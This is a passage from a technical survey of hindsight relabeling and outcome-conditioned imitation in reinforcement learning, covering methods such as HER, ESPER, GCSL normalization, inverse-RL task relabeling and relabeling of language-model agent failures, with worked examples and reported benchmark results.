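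Paster and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data and a perfect fit, a policy asked for an outcome reliably achieves it if and only if knowing the outcome doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment does next. For HER, the corresponding condition is a bias ratio of 1. Paster and colleagues point out that the problem doesn't show up on the usual benchmarks because they are deterministic or nearly so.

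Their repair, ESPER, labels attempts with something the agent controls. It learns to sort attempts into groups so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help a second network predict what the environment will do. It then labels each attempt with its group's average return. If the groups in the gambling game correspond to actions, every use of the gamble above is labeled −2.5, including the lucky ones, and requesting a return of 1 leads to the safe action.

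ESPER earned the full 1.0 in the gambling game, while the Decision Transformer earned about −0.02 at best. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81% of the time, a strong value-based method 70%, and the Decision Transformer 57%. Training the Decision Transformer on all of a five-million-step dataset instead of 5% of it didn't improve its performance, so a shortage of data doesn't explain its result.

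ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its sorting step can be sensitive to training settings. Paster and colleagues tested it only on returns. It is less clear what the average of a group should be when the goal is an image.

### How much randomness is too much

Few real environments are perfectly deterministic, so it matters how much damage a little noise does. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that learning from returns finds the best policy only under stricter conditions than value-based methods need. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), these conditions include a nearly deterministic environment and data that cover expert behavior.

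That result covers one round of training. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an agent repeatedly imitates its own relabeled attempts and uses the resulting policy to make new ones. They assumed unlimited data and finitely many states. In a deterministic environment, one round is enough for the agent to behave optimally on the commands the data cover. In an environment close enough to a deterministic one, the success rate stays near the optimum after any finite number of rounds.

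The proofs for repeating the process indefinitely need a further condition, such as a single best action in every situation that matters. Štrupl and colleagues avoid this condition by mixing a fixed share of random actions into the policy, but those random actions keep the agent from acting optimally.

Results can be erratic when the environment is not deterministic. In one example, an agent chooses once among three actions. Action A always reaches goal X, action B always reaches goal Y, and action C reaches X or Y with equal probability. Half the commands are for X, and half are for Z, a goal that no action can reach. After one round, the agent picks C a third of the time when the command is X, because half of the attempts with C ended at X. After two rounds, it reaches X on 87.5% of those commands, although A would have worked every time.

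If A and B occasionally miss, the success rate for X approaches 94.7% or 92.3% as the misses become rarer, depending on where they tend to land. One would expect it to approach 87.5%. The difference comes from the impossible goal Z. Without misses, the agent has no examples of reaching Z, so it acts at random when told to go there. Even a tiny chance of landing on Z by accident gives it examples to imitate. This changes what it does when told to reach Z, and because many of those attempts end at X, it also changes the training data for X.

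Further rounds don't always help either. In another example, with random movement among three states, the agent did best after the second or third round and then got worse. The reassuring result for nearly deterministic environments still applies to many robot tasks, but success on those tasks is little evidence that these methods would work for driving or conversation.

### A wrong belief or a different goal

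An agent that takes bad risks after HER training is wrong about how to reach its goal. The robot on the ice is still heading for the dock, but it estimates a 50% chance as 83%. USHER uses the same rewards and commands as HER and mainly changes how the network estimates outcomes. In these experiments, this change removed most of the reckless behavior.

Comparing an agent's estimates with its results can reveal a wrong belief. Schramm and colleagues did this with estimates from the start of each attempt, and HER generally predicted more reward in the random environments than it received. A robot that had come to prefer the ice patch as a destination could go there even while correctly estimating that it would rarely reach the dock. The trainer could also test for a wrong belief by adding a dry route as short as the icy one, since a robot that merely overrated the ice would switch to the dry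 route.

By this standard the freeze action doesn't cause a goal shift, because the frozen agent ends up in random places without favoring any. Its expected success on the intended tasks, J, still falls sharply. This doesn't necessarily mean the agent lacks the skill to reach its goals, since it might reach them reliably if it stopped choosing to freeze.

Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exact imitation of successful attempts never lowers the success rate, even in a random environment, as long as the criterion for success is fixed and the attempts come from the policy being improved. This method also discards failures, but an action that often fails leaves fewer successes to copy. If a robot tries the icy and dry routes equally often, a third of its successes come from the icy route. Imitating all its successes raises its success rate from 75% to 83%.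 HER, by contrast, compares the two routes' estimated values and takes the icy route every time.

The guarantee doesn't cover the examples from Štrupl and colleagues, where the training data for one goal include attempts made under other commands. Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, when the guarantee does apply, repeated rounds lead to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. In the gambling game, an agent that keeps imitating its own attempts that earned 1 would average −0.17 after one round, 0.30 after two and 0.61 after three. The loss after the first round comes from stopping early, so more data from the original policy wouldn't fix it, but new data from the improved policy would.

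When only a gamble can produce the requested return, every example to imitate is a lucky gamble, and further rounds of training would only make the agent gamble more consistently. Russo warns that training on attempts above a return threshold can speed up improvement at the risk of misalignment with the true objective. In this case the objective has changed. The designers wanted the highest average return, but the training rewards the best chance of a particular high return, however much the agent loses the rest of the time.

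## Imitating relabeled successes: how easy and frequent goals crowd out others

Russo's guarantee for imitating successes applies only to attempts made by the policy being improved. Relabeling usually breaks this condition, because the examples for "tape" then include attempts made under the command "container".

Outcome-conditioned imitation is supervised training in which a model learns to copy past actions, each labeled with the outcome it led to. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) describes a standard version, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL). The agent attempts various commanded goals, and the trainer relabels each attempt with states it reached. The agent's policy network then learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and the new label. The updated policy makes more attempts, and the cycle repeats.

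Imitating relabeled successes is simpler than hindsight experience replay because it needs no reward function or value estimates. But it copies every action in an attempt, including detours, so how often an action appears under a label strongly affects what the model learns.

### Averaging, then reweighting

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, showed that one round of this training amounts to two steps. Let β be the policy that made the attempts, and e a goal:

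β(a | s) = Σ p(e | s) · β(a | s, e)

π(a | s, e) ∝ β(a | s) · Q(s, a, e)

The first line averages the policies for all the commanded goals, weighting each goal e by p(e | s), which is how often e was the command when the agent was in state s. The second line multiplies each action's share in that average by Q, which measures how often the action led to e, with less weight on later arrivals. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", because the products must be rescaled so that the shares add up to 1.

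The second step always improves on the average policy, but the old policy for e may have been much better than that average, and reweighting may not make up the difference. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that one round can leave a policy worse than the one that collected the data, and further rounds can keep making it worse.

The formula already assumes unlimited data and a network that fits the data perfectly. More data or a larger model would therefore bring the trained policy closer to the formula without removing the fault.

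### An example with two goals

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. Action A leads to goal 1 with probability 0.7 and to goal 2 with probability 0.3. Action B leads to goal 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise to neither goal. The trainer commands each goal half the time, and the agent starts by choosing at random. It should learn to use A for goal 1 and B for goal 2.

Only A reaches goal 1, so after one round the agent always uses A when the command is goal 1. For goal 2, A's share becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.43, a small improvement on 0.5.

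The problem starts in the second round. Of 1,000 new attempts, 500 are aimed at goal 1, and all of these use A. About 150 of them miss and reach goal 2 instead. Of the 500 attempts aimed at goal 2, 214 use A and succeed 64 times, while 286 use B and succeed 114 times. After relabeling, goal 2 has 214 examples of A, most of them from failed attempts at goal 1, and 114 examples of B. A's share for goal 2 therefore rises to 0.65.

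The table shows how the agent behaves when the command is goal 2. The last two columns show the effect of normalization, a correction explained below.

| Round | Share of A, imitation | Success | Share of A, normalized | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.50 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.357 | 0.43 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.335 | 0.36 | 0.364 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.322 | 0.30 | 0.370 |
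| Limit | 1 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.400 |

Imitation ends with a success rate of 0.3 on goal 2, which is lower than the 0.35 from choosing at random and the 0.4 that was achievable. This is not visible in the average over both goals, which rises from 0.35 to 0.50 because the agent improves on goal 1.

Once A dominates, each round multiplies B's share under goal 2 by about two-thirds. Averaging halves the share, because the policy for goal 1 never uses B, and reweighting then raises it by a factor of only 0.4/0.3. If both goals were commanded equally often, B would persist only if it reached goal 2 more than twice as often as A. If goal 2 made up one command in ten, B would have to reach it more than ten times as often.

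This agent's goal has shifted in the behavioral sense. When told to reach goal 2, it now ends up at goal 1 in 70% of attempts, compared with 35% before training. It behaves the same way under both commands, in a way that suits goal 1, even though it has the skill to take action B at any time.

The attempts correctly show that B reaches goal 2 more often than A, but imitation mixes that rate with how often A was chosen, which is high because of another goal. This fault is different from the survivorship bias that makes value estimates too high in random environments, although the example also involves chance.

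### Dividing out the average

Eysenbach and colleagues' correction, normalized imitation, trains a second network to predict the agent's actions without seeing the goal. This network, π_N, learns how popular each action is overall. The new policy is then

new(a | s, e) ∝ β(a | s, e) · π(a | s, e) / π_N(a | s)

In the second round of the example, A makes up 65% of the examples for goal 2 and 71% of all actions, a ratio of 0.91. B makes up 35% and 29%, a ratio of 1.22. The two ratios are about 3 to 4, the same as the true success rates, so they no longer reflect how often A is chosen overall. Multiplying them by the current policy for goal 2 and normalizing reduces A's share from 0.43 to 0.36. Further rounds shrink A's share toward zero, and success approaches 0.4.

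An earlier version of this idea appears in *Planning from Pixels using Inverse Dynamics Models* (2020), which gives a one-step problem on which GCSL fails to converge. The paper's own method, GLAMOR, finds the correct policy using a separate model of how likely each action is in general.

Dividing by popularity is not quite enough when a task has more than one step, because Q then depends on what the agent does after its first action, and in the relabeled data the agent was often following a different command. To prove convergence, Eysenbach and colleagues also discard a relabeled attempt if its probability under the new goal differs from its probability under the commanded goal by more than a fraction ε. The final policy's return is then within 2γε/(1 − γ)² of the best possible return. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9 the bound is informative only if ε is below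 about 0.6%. The main experiments didn't discard anything, so the theorem supports the general idea more than the method they tested.

### How much averaging matters in practice

Eysenbach and colleagues found that a single round of imitation lowered the reward by about 13% in a problem with one state, a continuous range of actions and two equally frequent tasks. In a second problem, with three actions and three tasks, repeated imitation produced the best policy for one task but left performance on the other two worse than at the start. Normalization produced the best policy for all three.

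These are worst cases, because every task shares a single state. The next experiment used a small navigation problem with two goals, and the trainer commanded one goal nine times as often as the other. Both methods learned near-optimal routes to the frequent goal, but only the normalized one did so for the rare goal. The researchers computed each update exactly, so a shortage of data can't explain this difference.

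On the benchmark tasks from the original GCSL work, such as pushing a puck and opening a door, normalization made almost no difference, with a median gain of 3%. The researchers then skewed these tasks in two ways. In one, the data came from a trained policy that took its preferred action only 5% of the time and otherwise chose another action at random. The median gain there was 149%. In the other, they skewed the goals, for example by using only half of the door's possible angles, and the median gain was 62%.

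The larger figure is less relevant to competition between goals because it comes from a fixed dataset full of poor actions. The 62% figure is more relevant, but the researchers used the same skewed mix of goals for training and testing, so it doesn't measure success on goals that were rare in training. The navigation problem, though tiny, is the clearest evidence that a frequent goal crowds out a rare one. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that standard benchmarks may be accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform.

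Averaging does no harm when the goals call for similar actions. It can help, because examples for one goal then reduce the noise in what the agent learns about another. It has no effect when attempts at different goals pass through different states, because p(e | s) is then zero for all goals but one. The danger is greatest where goals share states but need different actions there, such as at a junction that leads to both the kitchen and the garage.

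Imitating relabeled successes is also safe in deterministic environments if the command includes the number of steps left, which is part of why Štrupl and colleagues could prove that one round is enough there. Any action with examples under such a command can still reach the goal on time, so an action's frequency in the data only affects the choice between equally good actions. Without a deadline, the model can still favor a slow route over a quick one because the slow route is more common.

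### Other ways to protect the commanded goal

If the designers want only one outcome, the trainer can command it every time, and there is nothing to average. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) tests this case with a robot policy that takes a quality level as part of its input. Relabeling assigns levels according to how attempts turned out. The experiment always commanded the best level and compared 1,800 attempts by a fixed policy with six rounds of 300 attempts, retraining between rounds. None of the fixed policy's successes was as smooth as the median attempt in the last round. Repeated relabeling can lead to behavior that the original policy almost never produced, at least when the commands don't compete.

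With several goals, the trainer could keep only the attempts that reached their commanded goal. Štrupl and colleagues point out that this turns the method into reward-weighted regression, an older algorithm that always converges to the best policy but learns more slowly because it uses far fewer examples. In the first round of the two-goal problem, it would discard half the examples for goal 2. With hundreds of hard goals, it would discard nearly everything, and training would again depend on rare successes.

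Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, kept the relabeled data but gave the goal more influence when the agent acts. Their network predicts actions with and without the goal, then exaggerates the difference. In the formula above, this replaces Q with Q to the power w, where w = 1 is plain imitation. Compared with the same type of network at w = 1, setting w = 3 raised the success rate on 17 of 24 simulated tasks and lowered it on three. On one task, in which the agent moved a cube and saw only images, the success rate rose from 13% to 37%.

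A higher w weakens the effect of popularity without removing it. In the second round of the two-goal problem, w = 3 would lower A's share under goal 2 from 0.65 to 0.51. But if A made up 90% of all actions, its share would still be 0.79. Frans and colleagues prove an improvement over the policy that ignores the goal, which is the same weak comparison as before.

A relabeled failure contains no sign that the agent missed its original goal. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, restore this information by using each attempt twice. The network learns that the actions were good for the goal they reached and, if the attempt ended far from the original goal, that they were poor for that one. A second network estimates whether the attempt ended far away, based on how many steps usually separate two situations.

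In one experiment, an agent was briefly trained to move right before it started learning to reach goals in all directions. Plain GCSL never recovered, because each trip to the right became a successful example for some goal on the right. The version with negative feedback performed almost as well as it did without the initial bias. One version of HER also failed to recover, so the weakness isn't limited to imitation.

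In another experiment, all the goals lay in one of four rooms for 20,000 attempts and then moved to the diagonally opposite room. GCSL did worst both before and after the change, while the agent with negative feedback returned to its earlier accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to attempts that still ended in the old room and so counted as successes for old-room goals. This is plausible, but they measured only distance to the goal, so an agent drawn to the old room and one that hadn't learned the way through two doorways would both have scored badly.

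### Choosing the task for each attempt

So far, each attempt has had an obvious label, the place it reached, but many tasks aren't about reaching a place. For example, a robot may have to move fast while saving energy. Every attempt then earns some reward on every task, so the trainer needs a rule for deciding which task an attempt is an example of.

Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, derived one from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behavior what task an agent was probably pursuing. The best label for a trajectory, according to their analysis, is a random draw with probabilities

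q(task | trajectory) ∝ p(task) · exp(return − log Z(task))

Here p(task) is how common the task is, and the return is the total reward the trajectory gets on it. Z(task) sums exp(return) over all possible trajectories, weighting each by how likely the environment makes it. Z is large when almost any behavior gets a high return on the task, so subtracting log Z removes the advantage of easy or generously scored tasks.

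Suppose a robot arm has two equally common tasks. "Stay above the table" gives a reward of 12 for nearly anything the arm does. "Open the drawer" gives a reward of 10 if the drawer opens and 0 otherwise, and random movements open it once in a hundred attempts. We can take Z as an average over random movements, since this changes it only by a factor that cancels out. Then log Z is 12 for the table task and log(0.99 + 0.01 · e¹⁰) = 5.4 for the drawer task.

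| Trajectory | Return on table task | Return on drawer task | Chance of label "drawer" without log Z | Chance with log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the drawer | 12 | 10 | 12% | 99% |
| Doesn't open it | 12 | 0 | 0.0006% | 0.4% |

Without log Z, relabeling assigns "stay above the table" to about 999 of every 1,000 random trajectories, including most of those that opened the drawer. With log Z, it assigns "drawer" to about 14, ten of which did open the drawer.

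Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot by adding a constant bonus to the reward for one task. A constant bonus doesn't change which behavior is best, so it shouldn't affect the labels. Without log Z, the labeling rule gave that task's label to a disproportionate share of the demonstrations, and the policy that imitated them performed badly. The bonus made no difference when the rule included log Z.

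Ordinary goal relabeling is a special case of the formula. If the reward is 0 for ending at the goal and minus infinity for ending anywhere else, only the goal a trajectory reached has a nonzero probability. Log Z then has no effect, which helps explain why HER works without it. Log Z matters when one state satisfies several goals. If half of random behavior collects wood and 1% makes a pickaxe, a trajectory that does both is 50 times as likely to be labeled "pickaxe" as "wood", assuming the two goals are equally common.

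Nobody can add up all possible trajectories, so the program estimates Z from a small batch. The estimate can be wrong for rare achievements. If a batch contains no trajectory that opens the drawer, the estimated log Z for that task is 0, and both tasks score 0 on every trajectory. Half the batch would then be relabeled as examples of opening the drawer. Q-learning could still work, because those attempts would be stored with zero reward, but imitation would train the model to copy them.

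On six goal-reaching problems, an off-policy learner trained at least as fast with this relabeling as with the alternatives, which included HER's final-state labels and random ones. Final-state labels did worse than random ones on some problems. The imitation results are weaker evidence because the baseline policy didn't receive the task at all.

Better labels don't solve the averaging problem. In the two-goal example, each attempt reaches at most one goal, so the inverse-RL labels are the same as before and goal A still crowds out the other.

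### Grading attempts against the agent's own record

*Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) addresses the same problem without computing Z. For each new trajectory, the method samples a set of candidate tasks and ranks the trajectory against the agent's recent attempts on each task. It then chooses the task on which the trajectory ranks highest. Adding a constant bonus to a task's scores doesn't change the ranks, so generous scoring doesn't make a task more likely to be chosen.

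Ties are common, and the program breaks them by taking the trajectory's return on each task and subtracting the return expected from the current policy. The attempt in which the arm opens the drawer ranks top on both tasks, since every attempt ties on the table task. But it earned exactly the expected 12 on the table task and almost 10 more than expected on the drawer task, so it gets the label "drawer". A version of the method that needs less computation uses only this difference. The expected return serves much the same purpose as log Z, except that it measures what the current policy can do.

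To check the labels directly, Li and colleagues trained a policy until it was good at many tasks, let it perform 1,000 of them, and tested whether each rule could recover the task from the behavior. They compared how heavily the original task and the chosen task penalized energy use. Ranking came fairly close to the original penalty, with some noise. The version that needs less compute was slightly more precise but failed when the penalty was large, probably because the value estimates weren't accurate enough. Choosing the task with the highest raw return did poorly.

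Both versions also learned faster and performed better in the end than random relabeling or no relabeling on all five groups of simulated tasks. These experiments used an off-policy learner that kept the original transitions and recomputed the rewards. The choice of learner matters because a mediocre attempt can rank first if the agent is bad at a task. An off-policy learner would still train on its low reward, whereas an imitator would treat the attempt as a demonstration.

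Labels can also be too detailed. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) examines robots whose hindsight goal is the full state, including the gripper, the joint angles and the speed of every part. In one attempt at moving a cube, the network's estimate of the remaining distance stayed near its maximum even as the cube arrived, because the robot's own state didn't match the goal. Labels that covered only the parts of the state specified by the task removed much of this problem. In a simple maze, where the state contains little besides position, the choice of label hardly mattered, and success rates stayed between 47.2% and 47.6%.

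Labels from much later in an attempt cause a different problem. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that training on more distant relabeled goals made policies worse at reaching nearby ones and made their actions less sensitive to the goal. Replacing some of the labels with random states from the dataset had the same effects. A likely reason is that a goal hundreds of steps away gives little information about what to do next, so the network learns to rely on the current situation instead. A policy that barely responds to its goal will do whatever is most common in the data.

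### Attempts that count as failures

The trainer can also decide that some attempts are not good examples of any task. In their 2022 paper, Eysenbach and colleagues handle these by labeling them with an added "failure" task. If nobody commands the failure task, this is the same as discarding them. Commanding it would be a mistake, because the policy for failing would then enter the average for every other task.

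One experiment compared two rules for labeling successes on a row of cells, where the agent had to learn to go far to the left or far to the right. The loose rule counted every cell except the starting one as a success for its side. The strict rule counted only the outermost cells and labeled everything else a failure. The strict rule left fewer but better examples, so it did worse when data were scarce and better when they were plentiful.

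A trainer who uses normalization should still include failed attempts when measuring how often each action is taken. Suppose action B in the two-goal example reached goal 2 only 20% of the time, while A reached it 30% of the time and was the better choice for both goals. B never reaches goal 1, so all of its labeled attempts would be examples of goal 2, compared with 30% of A's. If π_N learned only from labeled attempts, dividing by it would make B look more than three times as good as A for goal 2.

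## Replacing the written instruction for language models, agents and robots

When the goal is a position on a table or a total reward, a program can compute the hindsight label from the record. It can relabel some written instructions just as easily. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) relabels arithmetic problems in which a language model has to reach a target number. If the target was 24 and the model's steps lead to 22, the program calculates the result and changes the target in the prompt to 22, which can be checked with a calculator.

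Most instructions can't be read directly from the record of what an agent did. If an agent has searched the websites of seven suppliers, for example, the record doesn't state which request that fulfilled, so another model has to infer one. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a language model the list of observations and actions and asks which instruction the agent was following. The answers can be wrong, because the model may know too little about the environment or struggle with a long record.

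Many true descriptions also fit the same record, such as "visit a supplier's website", "compare seven suppliers" and "find the cheapest of seven suppliers". The method above keeps a proposed instruction only if the agent's estimated value is higher under it than under the original. This removes some useless labels but favors easy ones, since nearly any behavior succeeds at "visit a supplier's website". The log Z term corrected the same tendency in the drawer example.

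A true description can also leave out part of what the user asked for. Suppose the user set a price limit and the cheapest supplier was above it. "Find the cheapest of these seven suppliers" describes the search accurately but omits the limit.

### Training on wrong answers labeled as wrong

The first version of this idea for language models used only two instructions. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues gave a model questions along with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem" and sampled its answers with some randomness. A script then compared each final answer with the known one. If they differed, the script changed the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". They trained the model on all the resulting examples by ordinary supervised learning, then sampled new answers for the next round.

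Every label is true, and every answer is used for training. But part of the training teaches the model to give wrong answers, which nobody wants, so the method only helps if what the model learns about wrong answers carries over to right ones. The model's answers must also depend on the instruction. If the model gets 30% of the questions right, 70% of the examples are wrong answers, and a model that ignored the word "wrong" in the instruction would learn to keep getting 30% right.

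Zhang and colleagues added a contrastive loss to prevent this. It rewards the model for making each answer more likely under its own question and instruction than under those of other examples in the batch. But the other examples usually contain different questions, so a model could eliminate much of this loss using only the question.

With FLAN-T5-large, a Google language model, relabeling averaged 68% across 12 reasoning tasks. Training only on the correct answers averaged 56%, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 35%. More than half of relabeling's lead over training on correct answers comes from two tasks in which the model has to track five or seven objects as people swap them. On the five-object task, relabeling reached 61%, while the model trained on correct answers stayed at 16%, its score before training. On four of the other tasks, the two methods were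 within a point of each other or relabeling was slightly worse.

These scores come from new questions under the "correct" instruction, so they measure what the designers wanted. The wrong answers evidently didn't come to dominate the model's output. The reason is less clear, because the ablations test several other parts of the method but not the contrastive loss.

Chain of Hindsight, a method from the same month, instead includes bad answers in the text the model reads, so the model doesn't have to learn to produce them. The training text contains several outputs for the same prompt, each with feedback in words, such as a weak summary marked as worse, followed by a better one marked as better. The model learns to predict the preferred output after seeing the others. On summarization and dialogue, GPT-J, an open language model, did much better with this method than with either supervised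 fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Both methods use only a few labels, essentially "better" and "worse", so they can't label a failed answer as having done some other useful task.

### Turning an agent's failures into new requests

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, relabels the failures of language model agents that browse websites and call software tools. The pipeline has four stages:

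1. A program classifies the failure and discards runs that contain nothing useful or that have serious flaws, such as invented observations.
2. A language model lists what the agent actually found or did.
3. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes a new request that the run would satisfy and gives a confidence score. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checks this request against the full record. The first model gets up to three tries to write a request that both accept.
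4. A program turns the accepted requests and their runs into training examples.

As a fallback, the pipeline can also keep a request that narrowly missed the first model's threshold.

Ding tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak agent by the study's standards, produced 500 successes and 3,000 failures on 612 tasks, and the pipeline relabeled 2,144 of the failures. The table gives success rates on 200 other tasks for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters.

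| Training data | Success | Invalid labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | |
| Failures with their original requests | 13.9% | |
| Successes only | 17.8% | |
| Pipeline with random requests | 20.4% | |
| Pipeline without the confidence filter | 22.3% | 15.0% |
| Pipeline without preference pairs | 24.0% | 2.9% |
| Full pipeline | 26.5% | 2.9% |

Relabeling raised success by 8.7 points over training on successes only, but roughly half of that gain disappeared without the confidence filter. Human annotators estimated that about one label in seven was wrong without the filter, compared with 2.9% with it (about four of 137). They also judged 39% of the requests that the filter rejected to be valid, so the filter discards some good data too.

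Training on runs labeled with random requests may have beaten training on successes alone partly because much of what an agent has to learn doesn't depend on the request. It can learn to produce valid commands, read web pages and use search boxes from a run with any label. Even training on failed runs with their original requests raised success from 8.2% to 13.9%.

A stranger result is that the failed runs helped more when paired with random requests than with their original ones. An original request is close to what the agent did, so training on the pair teaches a specific mistake, such as returning a supplier above a limit when the request was for suppliers below it. A random request has so little to do with the run that the errors may partly cancel out. The two rows also differ in other ways, since the random version is an ablation of the full pipeline, which screens out the worst runs.

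The difference between 17.8% and 20.4% is also only about five tasks out of 200. Ding reports that the untrained model's score is deterministic, but 8.2% of 200 is 16.4 tasks, so these figures can't be simple shares of 200 tasks. They may be averages over categories. I would not conclude much from a gap of two or three points here, but the six-point gap between random and matching requests is harder to dismiss.

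### When the new request drops a constraint

Ding's example of a useful failure is an agent that searches seven suppliers and picks one just above a price cap. Its comparison is complete and correct, so the attempt is a good training example for a request without the cap. But a model trained on many such examples might learn to ignore caps.

Suppose an agent never reads the cap and always picks the first supplier in the list. In 200 of 1,000 requests with a cap, that supplier happens to be cheap enough. Relabeling leaves the cap in those 200 requests and removes it from the other 800. Every label is now true, and every example with a cap respects it. But the agent does the same thing in both groups, so a model that imitates these examples learns to pick the first supplier whether or not the request has a cap. The data contain lucky successes but no failures, which is the same survivorship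 bias that made the icy shortcut look safe.

AgentHER has a partial remedy in its preference pairs. These use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one example over another. Normally the two examples are different answers to the same prompt. Here they are the same run under two requests, with the new request preferred and the original rejected. Training increases

M = log [π(τ | new) / π₀(τ | new)] − log [π(τ | original) / π₀(τ | original)]

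where τ is the run, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before this training. M grows when the run becomes more likely under the new request or less likely under the original one. In the supplier example, the two requests may differ only in the cap, so the 800 pairs teach the model that the cap should change what it does.

The remedy has some weaknesses. The pair contains no example of a good response to the original request, and training on it makes the whole run less likely under that request, including the correct searches. The usual derivation of DPO also assumes that both answers have the same prompt, so that a term depending only on the prompt cancels out. Here the prompts differ and the term remains, so M doesn't measure a difference in reward as it does in ordinary DPO.

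Some requests are also impossible. In one of Ding's examples, the user wants a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that is open late on Sundays and has a vegan menu, but the city has no such restaurant. The new request asks for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, and the missing conditions are, in Ding's words, "satisfied vacuously". If an agent searched properly and reported that no starred restaurant existed, rejecting its run under the original request would discourage honest answers.

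Another published example looks like a labeling error. The user asks for a software project's open issues that have had no update for 30 days. The agent finds 11 open issues, keeps the eight updated within 30 days, and reports that there are no stale issues. If those counts are right, the other three were the ones the user wanted, but Ding treats this as a case where nothing matched. The new request is to list all open issues. Both models accepted it because the agent's first step had returned all 11, although its final summary covers only eight. A model trained on this pair would learn to leave out issues that the user asked for.

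Removing the preference pairs lowered success from 26.5% to 24.0%, so they seem to help overall. Ding also found large gains associated with failures in which the agent violated a constraint, which made up 31% of the WebArena failures. Neither result measures how often the trained agent ignored a price cap or a date.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, come closer to testing this. They trained language models on requests that averaged more than five constraints, such as a required length, format or style. Rules or a judge model check each constraint separately. Suppose the request is for two labeled paragraphs in capital letters, and the response has two labeled paragraphs in ordinary type. The method deletes the requirement for capitals and gives the response a reward of 1 under the shorter request. It also keeps the response paired with the full request,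 with a reward of 0.

This gives the model the same kind of contrast as Ding's pairs, but the reward for the full request comes from an explicit check. When selecting failures to replay, the program favors varied responses early in training and increasingly favors those that met most of their constraints, which limits how much a new request leaves out.

The main score is the share of requests whose response meets every constraint. It rose for all three models on all seven benchmarks, though it should have fallen if the models had learned to ignore the deleted constraints. Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, went from 71.2% to 83.6% on IFEval, a common test of instruction following. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the fraction of constraints met reached 79.1%.

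A model can therefore still learn to follow constraints when relabeling deletes them from instructions, at least when the original failures stay in the data as failures. None of the experiments removed those originals, so it's unclear how much of the protection comes from them. A total score could also hide a loss on a rare constraint, just as average success hid the loss on goal 2 in the two-goal example.

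### Which tasks the new requests cover

A relabeled dataset can also omit whole kinds of tasks. To check for this, Ding grouped the requests by meaning into 18 clusters. The 500 successes covered 11 clusters and the relabeled failures covered 14. Three clusters appeared only among the relabeled requests: price-range comparison, search across several sites and retrieval under a condition. Relabeling evidently preserved at least some constraints.

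The relabeled requests were also spread more evenly across clusters. Their entropy, a measure of spread, was 2.47, compared with 1.83 for the successes, which is equivalent to having about 12 equally common clusters instead of six. Part of the difference in coverage may reflect the number of requests, since 2,144 requests have more chances than 500 to land in a rare cluster.

Ding takes the difference between the two sets as a sign that the new requests complement the old ones. But the same difference would appear if relabeling had moved the data away from what users want. Distinguishing these two explanations would require comparing the relabeled requests with the intended mix of tasks, P, and measuring success on each kind of task.

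Ding then repeated the process, using failures of the newly trained model:

| Round | Agent that produced the failures | Failures accepted | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 71.5% | 26.5% |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-7B after round 1 | 68.4% | 27.9% |
| 3 | Qwen2.5-7B after round 2 | 66.0% | 28.2% |

Ding attributes the falling acceptance rate to a better agent failing mostly on harder tasks, where failures are harder to relabel. The fall is mildly reassuring, because an agent drifting toward whatever is easy to relabel would probably produce failures that the pipeline accepted more often. But the agent changed between the first two rounds, which makes their rates harder to compare, and most of the benefit came from the first round anyway.

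### Rewriting the steps or repeating the task

AgentHER changes the request but not the run. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduced ECHO, which also changes the steps. After each attempt, a language model summarizes what happened, lists goals the agent could have reached and writes a short plan for each one. The plans go into a text memory that the agent reads on later attempts. If the memory already has a plan for the same goal, ECHO keeps the shorter one.

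In one attempt, the agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way. ECHO stored directions to the star. The agent had never picked up the star, so this label describes something that could have happened and might be false. Hu and colleagues tested 40 of the plans by giving them to the agent, which reached the goal in 34 cases. Two of the six failures came from impossible steps in the plan, and in the other four the agent didn't follow the plan.

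The tests of ECHO used GPT-4o in small grid worlds, where the agent had to fetch one object after another from the same rooms. ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than that of an agent without a memory and 42% higher than that of the next best method. On a second benchmark, where the agent had to answer questions by contacting simulated colleagues, ECHO used about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the basic agent, but Reflexion, a method that stores general advice, was slightly more accurate. ECHO can also skip writing a plan when the right answer is unclear.

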